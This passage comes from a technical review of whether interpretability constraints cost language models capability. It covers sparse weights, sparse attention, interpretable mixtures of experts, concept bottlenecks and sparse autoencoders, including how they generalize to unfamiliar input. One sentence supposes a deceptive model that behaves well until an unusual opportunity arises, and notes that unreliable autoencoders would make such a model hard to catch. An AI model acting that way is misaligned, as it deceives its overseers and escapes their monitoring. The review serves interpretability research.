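Gao, Rajaram and colleagues start from a design close to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After each training step, they keep the largest weights and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return later because training still calculates an update for every position in the matrix. They gradually lower the share of weights that may be nonzero, usually over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. In most places in the network, only a quarter of the activations may be nonzero.

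These models are small. A typical one has eight layers, reads at most 256 tokens and was trained only on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. One component stays dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. The table improves the loss and spares the sparse weights from memorizing common token pairs. It is easy to read, so it does little harm to interpretability, but it means some of the models' capability comes from weights exempt from the sparsity constraint.

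To measure interpretability, the researchers used their 20 two-choice coding tasks. In one, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest group of neurons and channels that keeps the loss at 0.15 nats when all the others are frozen at their average activation. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. The size of the circuit is the number of nonzero weights connecting the neurons and channels that remain.

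Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary Python text. The researchers generally summarize circuit sizes with a geometric mean, which limits the influence of large circuits. Two circuits with 10 and 1,000 connections have a geometric mean of 100 but an ordinary mean of 505. Some circuits may therefore have shrunk by much less than a factor of 16. The researchers also worked out by hand three circuits that they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

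### What equal loss costs in compute

The 16-fold figure compares models with similar loss, so it can't measure how much sparsity reduces capability. That reduction is reflected in the extra compute sparse models need. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense models, both to train and to run. A sparse model therefore performs like a dense model trained with 0.1% to 1% of the compute, which puts it roughly two and a half to four years behind if training methods become six times as efficient each year.

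Other comparisons within the same family of models lead to different conclusions. More sparsity raises the loss when the total number of weights is fixed. When the number of *nonzero* weights is fixed instead, a larger and therefore sparser network has lower loss and smaller circuits, so a developer who counted only nonzero weights could report that sparsity improves capability. The amount of training data also matters, because Gao and colleagues found that training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

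Leo Gao, the lead author, has defended this tradeoff in a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. He values weight sparsity because it guarantees that the model's parts have few connections and no accidental ones. But he says this comes "at a terrible cost" in training, and he calls the need to train a special model a downside.

### Why slow hardware differs from lost skill

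Much of the extra compute is needed because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, and these units can't skip zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix. On Nvidia's H100, they can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the other units together.

Suppose a sparse model has a million nonzero weights spread over matrices with a billion entries. The fast units process all billion entries, a thousand times as many as necessary. The slower units can process only the million nonzero ones, but at about a sixteenth of the speed. In practice, Gao and colleagues found the slower units more efficient only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

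This penalty makes a model slower and more expensive to run on every task alike, but it doesn't make any answer worse, so a capability benchmark can't detect it. Better software or different chips could reduce the penalty, although Gao and colleagues argue that even a purpose-built chip would need extra wiring to bring each scattered weight to the right place, so sparse models could never fully match the efficiency of dense ones.

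Their range of 100 to 1,000 also includes waste in training. For example, many neurons stop doing anything during training, and better methods might prevent this. Some of the extra compute may be necessary, since a network that can't share neurons among features needs more neurons. The estimate doesn't separate these causes, so we can't use it to work out how much of the extra compute would remain on ideal hardware.

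The distinction matters less to a developer with a fixed budget, who can't afford the sparse model with equal loss and would have to use a much weaker one. Gao and colleagues think such sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways forward, making the training more efficient and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

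In an early attempt at extraction, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned translations between their activations at each layer. They changed a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. As with a sparse autoencoder, users would keep the full model, and the drawback would be whatever the sparse copy failed to explain.

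### Whether sparse models fail on different tokens

Gao and colleagues compared the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens to see whether the sparse models were missing particular skills. The losses were strongly correlated, about as much as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. Mostly the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models, which is evidence against a large decline concentrated in one skill.

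The check covers only small models, Python code and the prediction of one token at a time. A correlation can also miss a decline confined to a few tokens, because most of the variation in loss comes from the difference between easy and hard tokens. Suppose token losses have a standard deviation of 2 nats, and two dense models' losses correlate at 0.95. If one model gets worse by 2 nats on a random 1% of tokens, the probability it gives the correct token falls sevenfold there, but the correlation drops only to 0.945 and the average loss rises by 0.02 nats. Reporting results separately for each kind of token, such as closing brackets or variable names, would be a more sensitive test.

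### Are the small circuits real?

It is also uncertain how much the extra compute improves interpretability. A researcher who repeated the experiment on simple English stories found that sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

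The same researcher then gave the search algorithm a nonsense task, in which the "right" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for the genuine pronoun task. A search that can find a circuit for a behaviour the model never learned may also find the wrong circuit for one it did learn. Some parts did change their role once the rest of the network was switched off. In the reduced network, one part tracked whether a sentence was a question, which it did not do in the full network.

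In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search for circuits used only sentences with a man and a woman, where a circuit can get the right answer from either person's gender. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong because they used a shortcut that the full model didn't rely on.

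These results undermine the search algorithm more than sparse training. The replication also switched parts off by setting them to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller but, as the researcher acknowledged, perhaps less faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had some evidence that their circuits mattered to the full model. Removing a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, and they used the circuit for counting brackets to predict correctly that the model would fail on long lists. But they say their circuits fall short of the strictest tests of faithfulness. The dense models went through the same search, so the 16-fold ratio could hold under a better one, but checking this would require repeating the comparison.

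Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights rather than circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "inside a quotation, after a speech verb". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. They accepted the rule if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. They rejected any rule that applied to more than half of the text.

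In the Python model from Gao and colleagues, 15.0% of the nonzero weights had rules that reliably passed on text the rule-writer hadn't seen. The closest thing to a matched comparison is between two story models with the same architecture, where 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70M, another dense model, 0.4% passed. These results are evidence that sparsity has a real benefit that doesn't depend on the circuit search, though most weights in every model still lack a reliable rule. A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, not everything it does.

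Comparing percentages of nonzero weights understates how few unexplained weights the sparse story model has, and hides the fact that the dense model has more explained ones. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so 10,000 positions in its matrices hold about 200 nonzero weights. Roughly 19 of those would have a reliable rule and 181 would not. In the dense model, the same number of positions would hold 150 weights with a rule and 9,850 without, which is more than 50 times as many unexplained weights as in the sparse model.

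### Do the tangled connections help?

If the connections that make a dense network hard to read do nothing useful, removing them shouldn't worsen its performance. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this at Anthropic with a one-layer model of 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They looked for interference weights, which connect interpretable parts of the model but are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. Superposition should produce these weights because features that share dimensions also affect one another's connections.

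One clear case is the model's completion of the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows it in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, so the error rarely appears in the output, but the connection can only make the predictions worse.

To study such connections, the researchers rewrote the model as about 331 million explicit connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They estimated how much each connection changed the model's predictions, then removed the least influential first. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Keeping only 1%, about as many connections as the original model has parameters, badly damaged performance.

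Much of the tangle can therefore be removed without harm, but the rest is too large to be noise. In a random sample, nearly half of the connections lowered the loss on average, and tens of percent did so by a statistically clear margin. Because the rewritten model is so large, that amounts to tens of millions of helpful connections, far more than the 2.9 million parameters that produce them. The harmful connections seem to be a side effect of storing so many helpful ones in so few parameters. A constraint that bans such sharing would remove both kinds unless the network became much larger.

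The benefit is also spread very unevenly across connections. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% provide 99%. A simplified model could keep 90% of the benefit while discarding most of the connections that help only a little or only occasionally.

This is one tiny model, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. The researchers also suspect that a better choice of features would make the same computation look much sparser. If they are right, the count of helpful connections is higher than the number a well-designed interpretable model would need.

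### Sparse attention at a chosen loss

The claim of an almost free constraint is strongest for attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took finished models and trained them further to use as few of these links as possible. Each link has a gate that is either open or shut. With $\mathbb{E}[|A_l|]$ for the expected number of open gates in layer $l$, training solves

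$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}[|A_l|] \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta) \le \tau,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ is its loss and $\tau$ is a limit that the researchers set in advance. When the loss is below the limit, training pushes harder to shut gates, and when the loss rises above it, the pressure eases.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links open, and OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, kept 0.44%. On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, nine attention heads (the units in each attention layer) explained 90% of GPT-2's behaviour, where it had previously taken 61. Across several tasks, circuits had between 5 and 97 times fewer links.

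Draye and colleagues chose the loss limits as an input to the experiment and set them slightly above the original models' losses: 3.50 nats against 3.48 for GPT-2, and 2.29 against 2.25 for OLMo. The final losses came within 0.01 of these limits. They describe this as retaining the original pretraining loss. On the invented scaling curve used earlier, a rise from 2.25 to 2.29 would give a compute-equivalent of about 70%, a far smaller reduction than for weight sparsity.

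The sparse version of OLMo also received two more weeks of training on one GPU, while the baseline received none. The baseline might have improved with the same training, in which case the real gap is wider. Draye and colleagues ran a fairer test on Llama 3.2 1B, training a dense and a sparse version on the same 5 billion tokens. They then tested how well each could find a piece of information hidden in a long text. The dense version scored 91.8% and 92.5% on two such tests, and the sparse version scored 91.9% and 92.2%, so retrieval showed no measurable loss. The researchers call this preliminary, and retrieval is only one of the skills that depend on attention.

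Sparse attention probably carries a so much smaller penalty than sparse weights because it restricts the model much less. The weights stay dense, every open link still carries a whole list of numbers, and the large processing blocks between attention layers are unconstrained. Work that used to depend on many links could move into those blocks, where it is no easier to follow. The method does reorganize the computation, since only 40% to 50% of the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original.

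### What Monet and MoE-X hold equal

Park and colleagues built Monet with 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing them separately would take far too many weights, so Monet assembles each expert from two parts, one from each of two sets of 512. For each token, a router scores the parts in both sets and combines the best matches. Park and colleagues hoped that experts this narrow would each handle one recognizable topic. One expert, labeled "Chemical Compounds" in the paper, responds to the symbols in formulas such as SO2, but also to the "F" in "Formula F2".

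Park and colleagues trained dense models for comparison, with the same 100 billion tokens and the same training settings. They matched total parameters roughly, with slightly more for Monet. These are the scores for the better of two Monet designs at 4.1 billion parameters and a dense model with 3.8 billion, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with five:

| Benchmark | Dense, no examples | Monet, no examples | Dense, five examples | Monet, five examples |
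|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.4% | 38.0% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| ARC | 57.8% | 54.7% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| WinoGrande | 57.1% | 55.7% | 57.8% | 56.4% |
| PIQA | 76.0% | 75.1% | 77.1% | 76.1% |
| SIQA | 42.6% | 43.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 41.2% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 43.8% |
| HellaSwag | 61.8% | 60.4% | 64.5% | 61.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 40.4% | 38.9% | 57.4% | 52.5% |
| Mean | 52.0% | 51.1% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

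The ratio of the mean scores is 98% without examples and 97% with five. Guessing would average about 32% on these tests, and subtracting that from both means lowers the ratios to 95% and 93%. The loss is still small, and the models compared here are much more closely matched than Steerling-8B and the other developers' models it was compared with.

The scores on individual tests don't suggest that one particular skill is missing. Without examples, the largest drop was on ARC, and scores on SIQA (social reasoning) and OpenBookQA (elementary science) rose. With five examples, the ARC drop shrank from 3.1 points to 1.0, and CommonsenseQA accounted for more than a third of the total decline. CommonsenseQA's usual evaluation set has 1,221 questions, so its 4.9-point drop is about 2.4 standard errors. That is weaker evidence than it would be if CommonsenseQA were the only test, because the drop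 is the largest of eight differences. In the two smaller pairs of models, CommonsenseQA scores dropped by only 0.5 and 1.0 points.

All eight benchmarks supply the possible answers, although the paper calls them open-ended. They don't measure written answers, mathematics or programming. Compute may also have differed, because models with equal parameters and data don't necessarily do equal work per token. Monet's other design averaged 50.3% without examples and 53.5% with five, so its losses were about twice as large.

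*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, whose router favours experts predicted to have few active neurons for the current token. Within each expert, most neurons stay at zero. The main comparison with dense models matches the number of *active* parameters, so MoE-X can have many more parameters in total. Monet's comparison mostly rules out this advantage.

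Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X performs comparably to dense models on chess and ordinary language, and has a better perplexity than GPT-2. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss in nats, so like the loss, it hides differences between skills. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is a weak baseline. "Comparable" means something different for Monet and for MoE-X, so a reader can't use the two claims to decide which constraint reduces capability less.

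### Which baseline a modular model needs

Even a well-matched dense baseline may be the wrong one for a mixture of experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), Herbst, Wermter and Lee tested how well a single neuron could detect a given concept, and how much adding more neurons helped, in both ordinary mixtures of experts and dense models. They report that one neuron was often nearly enough in an expert, while dense models did much worse with only one. The difference grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts.

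Nobody had constrained those experts to be interpretable. If ordinary experts are already easier to read, part of Monet's interpretability advantage over a dense model comes from using experts at all, not from the interpretability constraint. Comparing Monet with a dense model may also misstate how much the constraint reduces capability, because a mixture of experts with the same compute could be a stronger baseline. Comparing Monet with an ordinary mixture of experts, trained on the same data with the same total and active parameters, would separate the two effects.

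Clearer neurons don't make a whole expert easy to describe. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that each expert handles a collection of unrelated, fine-grained features instead of one broad domain. Its method used such features to explain routing in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with 57% higher detection accuracy than an earlier approach.

Some researchers train a network to form separable modules without adding a router. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) uses a training penalty to encourage small image classifiers to divide into groups of neurons with few connections between groups, and reports little reduction in accuracy. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies a related idea to networks that learn by trial and error. It penalizes connections between distant neurons so that neurons that work together end up close together.

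With this approach, researchers can keep the architecture fixed and see the loss directly in accuracy. But small image tasks leave plenty of spare capacity, so results on them are weak evidence about language tasks. Visible groups may also not correspond to separate functions. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that two modules specialized when the connections between them were sparse, but even a moderate number of connections entangled their functions. A mild penalty might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly because it barely separates the functions, and a stronger one could reduce it more.

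### One symbol per method

The 2026 survey of interpretable architectures by Gao, Meng and colleagues summarizes each method's performance with a single symbol meaning improved, similar or reduced. It rates both Monet and MoE-X as similar, although one comparison held total parameters equal and the other held active parameters equal. Monet's symbol also covers two designs and two ways of prompting, across which the average loss ranged from 0.9 to 3.2 points.

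The survey marks weight-sparse models with the symbol for a tradeoff. That fits a comparison at equal size, but at equal loss the right symbol would be "similar", and the whole difference would be in compute. The survey rates compute in separate columns, as very high for training but low for inference. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues put both at 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model. The low inference rating would make sense if the survey counted only multiplications by nonzero weights, but current hardware can't deliver most of that saving.

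The survey describes its table as a quick reference, not a full evaluation, and readers can use it to find relevant papers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, also has a summary table, which lists one main limitation per method. Weight sparsity is listed as unstable to train and difficult to scale, and sparse attention as requiring fine-tuning of a trained model. Neither entry gives the size of a capability loss.

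The symbols are most misleading for methods with a bypass channel. Gao, Meng and colleagues mark strict concept bottlenecks as a tradeoff, and mark hybrid bottlenecks, which let extra information go around the concepts, as similar. A developer who chose by that column would pick the hybrid without learning how much of each prediction the concepts no longer explain.

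## Generalization to new kinds of input

The scores compared so far come mostly from familiar kinds of input, such as web text, Python code and exam questions. A constraint could leave those scores almost unchanged and still weaken a model on out-of-distribution input, which is input of a kind that the model or its simplified copy was not trained on. The most direct evidence comes from simplified copies of finished models, because researchers can give the copy and the original the same unfamiliar input and compare their answers.

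### Why a close fit can fail elsewhere

A common way to simplify a model is to record its activations on some sample text and keep only the directions in which they are largest on average. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ on a share $p$ of the inputs and is absent from the rest. If $x$ is the list of activations and $v$ is the feature's direction, with length 1, dropping that direction adds an average squared error of

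$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot x)^2\big] = p\,a^2.$$

A common feature with strength 1 on every input contributes 1 to the average squared strength. A rare feature with strength 3 on 1% of inputs contributes 0.09. A simplification that can keep only one direction keeps the common feature and misses 8% of the total. On a new kind of text where the rare feature appears in half of the inputs, that feature contributes 4.5, and the same simplification misses 82%.

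Training sparse autoencoders creates similar pressure, because it also minimizes an average error over sample text. The error is not weighted by what each direction does, so the autoencoder can drop a weak direction even if that direction determines the model's answer.

This argument covers simplifications that researchers fit to data after training. A constraint imposed during training changes what the model learns, and the resulting rule might carry over to new input better or worse than the rule the model would have learned without the constraint.

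### A test with brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on strings of balanced brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. For example, "([]{" can continue with "}" but not with ")". They used 20 bracket types and trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings nested at most ten levels deep. They scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions away from the opening brackets they matched, where guessing among the types would be right 5% of the time.

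The researchers built test sets that differed from the training data in separate ways. Some strings had a familiar structure but different bracket types. For example, "()[]" and "{}()" share a structure because both go open, close, open, close. Other strings had structures that never occurred in training. Because the familiar structures were all short, the researchers split the new ones into short and long sets to separate the effect of novelty from that of length. A last set had strings nested up to 20 levels deep.

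The original models were perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings. They seemed to use a method that a person could have written. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second finds the most recent unclosed bracket at that depth.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention. Attention compares a list of numbers for the current token, its query, with a list for each earlier token, its key, and takes most information from the tokens whose keys match best. The researchers tried three simplifications:

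- Projection keeps only the few directions in which keys and queries are largest on a sample of 1,000 training strings.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries from that sample into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its nearest group.
- One-hot attention takes everything from the single best match and nothing from the other tokens. It doesn't depend on any sample.

With only four directions, the projected model chose the same bracket as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar structures. On new structures, its choices differed considerably from those of the original, which was still nearly always right. Testing only on familiar structures would therefore make the other directions seem to do nothing. Clustering produced the same pattern.

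The errors suggest that the simplified model lost finer details about bracket depth. The strongest directions encode coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. That is often enough for easy strings, but a model with only this information can confuse depth 4 with depth 6. Even with eight directions, the simplified model did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original model succeeded.

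One-hot attention, by contrast, matched the original on every test set except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. In many of the cases where it helped, the original had given the right bracket the most attention but had spread some over others, and the restriction removed that distraction. So a restriction can improve generalization when it happens to suit the task, and lower agreement with the original doesn't always mean the model is less capable.

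### From brackets to computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer models that predict the next character of a program. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP, Go and more deeply nested Java. They simplified one attention head at a time by projection. They counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so harder text alone couldn't explain a gap.

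Agreement was lower in the unfamiliar languages than in Java, and the difference was statistically significant. The gap was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which a model can often guess from the few characters before them. It was larger for closing brackets and largest for names that had already appeared in the function, which the model has to find and copy exactly. Simplifying one head cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

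This partly supports the earlier guess that constraints do the most harm where a prediction needs an exact computation. But deeper nesting produced no visible gap in Java, unlike in the bracket strings. Friedman and colleagues think this may be because brackets in code come with other clues, so a model can often pick the right bracket without counting.

The models were small, and simplifying several components at once might do more damage. Part of the failure may be avoidable. If the sample used to fit a simplification included some unusual inputs, the simplification might keep the directions that matter for those inputs. The researchers expect this to help in some cases but not all, since a feature can matter for generalization and still be weak in every sample.

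### Autoencoders on longer and different texts

In 2024, two researchers ran a similar check on published sparse autoencoders for the smallest version of GPT-2. The autoencoders were trained on 128-token passages. The researchers gave the model 1,024-token passages from the same kind of web text and replaced one layer's activations at a time with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstructions were reasonable up to position 128. Beyond that, they became much less accurate and far more features were active at once, especially in the early layers, and the model's predictions got worse.

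The researchers also tested the autoencoders on 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a short passage. GPT-2 got 26.6% right on its own. Reconstructing early layers did little harm, while reconstructing late layers lowered the score appreciably. The Children's Book Test asks for a missing word after 20 sentences of a story, which is far longer than the passages the autoencoders were trained on. GPT-2 scored 41.9% on its own and kept about two thirds of that score with a late layer reconstructed. With an early layer reconstructed, which had done little harm on LAMBADA's short passages, it scored about 0%.

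One reader who commented on the results was pleasantly surprised that the loss stayed low up to about 200 tokens, well past the training length, but saw the rest of the results as further evidence that autoencoders are unreliable even slightly outside their training data. Such unreliability would be a problem for anyone hoping to catch a model that behaves well until an unusual opportunity arises. Another reader replied that unusual behaviour need not involve unusual activations, because a model could process a new situation with entirely familiar features.

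A third suggested a narrower cause. GPT-2 adds a list of numbers to each token to mark its position, and the autoencoders had not been trained on the marks for positions after 128. One of the researchers agreed that this probably explained most of the error in the earliest layer, but doubted that it explained the error in later layers, where the position marks are a small part of the total.

Results from a newer model are consistent with position marks being at least part of the problem. Llama-3.1-8B handles position inside its attention layers instead of adding marks to the tokens. The autoencoders in *Llama Scope* (2024) were trained on its activations from passages of up to 1,024 tokens. On 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens, reconstruction error in the last 1,024 positions was only 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features rose from 50 to 55. This test measured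 only reconstruction error, so it does not show how much the model's answers would suffer. The autoencoders also worked on the chat version of the model. One of them raised the loss by 0.162 nats in the base model and by 0.090 in the chat model, although *Llama Scope* warns that chat text may simply be easier to predict from damaged activations.

Other researchers have tested whether autoencoder features stay useful. They train a probe, a small classifier that detects some property of the text from a model's activations, and then test it on changed text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) covers eight such changes, including translating the text and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes built on autoencoder features often did worse on the changed text than logistic regression on the model's raw activations.

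*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looks at whether a model's activations can be used to tell that a question is answerable. On familiar data, the best single features were about 80% accurate and ordinary probes about 90%. A few features matched the probes on unfamiliar data, but choosing features by their score on familiar data often missed them. Combining several features raised accuracy on familiar data but did not beat the best single feature on unfamiliar data.

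### New combinations of familiar features

Input can also be new because it combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations, where the true features are known. In the simplest version, the training data pairs feature A with feature B, and B with C, but never A with C. An autoencoder can then fit the data well without separating A from B, because A never appears without B. The test is to tell whether A is strongly active when it is paired with C.

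The autoencoders did poorly on the new combinations, and more training data didn't close the gap. The task was solvable, since a slower method that searches for the best set of features for each input, using the true feature directions, was about 97% accurate on these combinations, even with 10,000 possible features. When the researchers ran this search with the directions the autoencoders had learned, accuracy barely improved, so the learned directions were the main problem.

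The failure therefore comes from current training methods, not from sparse descriptions themselves. An older way of learning the directions did much better with up to 500 features, reaching 92% on new combinations compared with 83% for a simple probe, but it also failed at larger sizes.

Nobody has shown the same failure directly in a language model. On real activations from Gemma 2, a probe on autoencoder features averaged 94.6% and one on the raw activations averaged 95.6%, but the test text was the same kind as the training text. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts.

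### A failure that dense models share

All of these experiments compare a copy with its original. When researchers train the constrained model separately and it fails on unusual input, they may blame the constraint. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues illustrate why that can be a mistake.

One of these models had to decide whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it was nested. Its circuit detects opening brackets and then averages the result over all the tokens so far, instead of counting them. A later attention head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. With $d$ opening brackets in $n$ tokens, the average is roughly

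$$\frac{d}{n}.$$

Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens but still has two opening brackets, its average falls to 0.1 and the model treats it as flat.

The full model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, as the researchers had predicted from the circuit. They could also make it close a flat list with too many brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

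In the first result, the constrained model learned a crude shortcut that fails on long input. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so small models seem to learn this shortcut from this data with or without the constraint. Sparsity seems only to have made the shortcut easier to find.

A failure is evidence of a capability cost only if the constrained model loses more than its baseline does. If $b$ and $c$ are the scores of the baseline and the constrained model, the extra loss on new input is

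$$(b_{\text{new}}-c_{\text{new}})-(b_{\text{familiar}}-c_{\text{familiar}}).$$

Suppose the baseline falls from 95% on short lists to 60% on long ones, and the constrained model falls from 90% to 54%. The constrained model has lost 36 points, but the gap between the two has grown by only one point, from 5 to 6.

The dense baselines had similar ability to the sparse model but used far less training compute. A dense model trained with as much compute as the sparse model might have learned to count properly. In that case, the failure would be due to sparsity after all, because the constraint used up the compute that could have prevented it.

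### Bypass channels on unfamiliar input

A concept bottleneck with a bypass channel can also fail when the bypass receives unfamiliar information. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, using image classifiers, including ones that identify birds. They added noise to the photographs and then let an expert correct the model's concept scores.

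In a strict bottleneck, the expert's corrections replace everything the second step receives. Once the expert had corrected every concept, the model was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones. Models with a bypass did better on clean photographs when the list of concepts was incomplete, but on noisy ones they stayed significantly less accurate even after every correction. The bypass still carried distorted information from the photograph, which the expert could not correct. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

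Their remedy is to weaken the bypass when the model is unsure of a concept, which happens more often with unfamiliar images. If $\bar{c}$ is the fixed representation of a concept, $r(x)$ is the extra information from the image $x$, and $H$ is the uncertainty of the concept score on a scale from 0 to 1, the second step works from

$$\bar{c} + (1-H)\,r(x).$$

The extra information passes through in full when the score is confident and disappears when the score is completely uncertain. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which suggests that a bypass doesn't have to cause the poisoning.

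Steerling-8B also has a bypass, its residual, but it isn't clear that the same thing would happen with language as with bird photographs. The average concept contribution of 0.876 doesn't show whether the residual contributes a larger share when the text is unusual. Computing the contribution separately for familiar and unfamiliar text would be an easy way to check.

Madsen and colleagues met a related problem when they tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its hidden states, which its main training run had not included. Roughly a third of concepts, mainly less common ones, failed to activate however strongly the researchers added them, and the quality of the writing fell. Steering worked better and produced better text after the later training run, which included the steering phases. A named concept may therefore describe ordinary text well but not work as a control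 until the model has been trained with steering.

A theoretical guarantee doesn't remove the need for such tests. Barbiero and colleagues point out that their constraints hold even outside the training distribution because they are built into the model's architecture. That guarantee covers the model's interpretability but not its accuracy. A model could follow its readable rule on a new kind of input and still get the answer wrong because the rule doesn't apply there.

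### Tests on deliberately new tasks

The most direct test would compare a constrained language model with a matched baseline on tasks that neither could have practised. ARC-AGI puzzles are a well-known example. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after an unstated change and must apply the same change to a new grid. Nobody seems to have published such a test for concept-bottleneck, weight-sparse or interpretable modular language models. The similarly named ARC-Challenge, on which Steerling-8B nearly matched its peers, is a set of school science questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalization among the open problems of interpretability research.

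*Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (2024) studies how many experts a model should use when it has to combine skills in new ways, but it doesn't measure how much capability is lost by making the experts interpretable. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) compares ordinary mixtures of experts with dense models with the same total number of parameters. The mixtures did equally well at recalling facts but worse at reasoning. If interpretable experts behave the same way, a benchmark average weighted toward factual knowledge would overstate how well a modular model handles new problems. However, part of the reasoning gap may come from matching the models on total rather than active parameters.

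*From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that explicit concepts alone don't ensure that a model will do better on new tasks. Designers sometimes expect them to help, because a person who understands "red" and "triangle" can recognize a red triangle without having seen one. But even when the units in a bottleneck are sensible, the model can still combine them through learned associations instead of reusable rules. The paper adds that the field has no common framework for comparing such designs.

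A good test of new combinations is also hard to build. Researchers train a model on some combinations of functions, such as sorting and filtering a list, and then test it on others. Results have been inconsistent, and in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and Yuan (2026) attribute much of the inconsistency to how researchers divide the combinations between training and testing. Some test combinations are equivalent to ones the model saw in training. Filtering a list and then sorting it usually gives the same result as sorting and then filtering, so a model that has practised one order may not need to generalize to handle the other. Tests with many such pairs can greatly overestimate generalization.

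Without matched tests, we don't know whether the constraint makes a model generalize better or worse. A constrained model might do relatively worse on new tasks because it has dropped rare features that familiar benchmarks seldom need. It might also do relatively better, as one-hot attention did on deeply nested brackets, if the constraint rules out shortcuts that work only on familiar data. A model that keeps 90% of its baseline's score on ordinary benchmarks could keep 50% or 100% on new tasks, and no published result for these designs narrows that range much.

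Testing today's interpretable models on ARC-AGI puzzles might not help, because models this small would probably solve too few to show a difference. The bracket task from Friedman and colleagues suits their size better. Researchers could train a weight-sparse and a dense transformer on the same strings, match them once by loss and once by compute, and compare them on new structures and deeper nesting. The task has exact answers, and its test sets already separate several kinds of novelty. The dense models have only two layers, so the experiment would need very little compute.

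## Long tasks and extended reasoning

On a long task, a model has to get many steps right in a row, which short benchmark questions barely test. If a program needs fifty edits, the model has to get all fifty right or find and fix its mistakes. A constraint could make each step less reliable by too little to show on an ordinary test, yet still greatly reduce the length of the tasks the model can finish.

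### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, that its errors are independent, and that it never repairs one. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. The 50% horizon is the number of steps at which this chance falls to one half:

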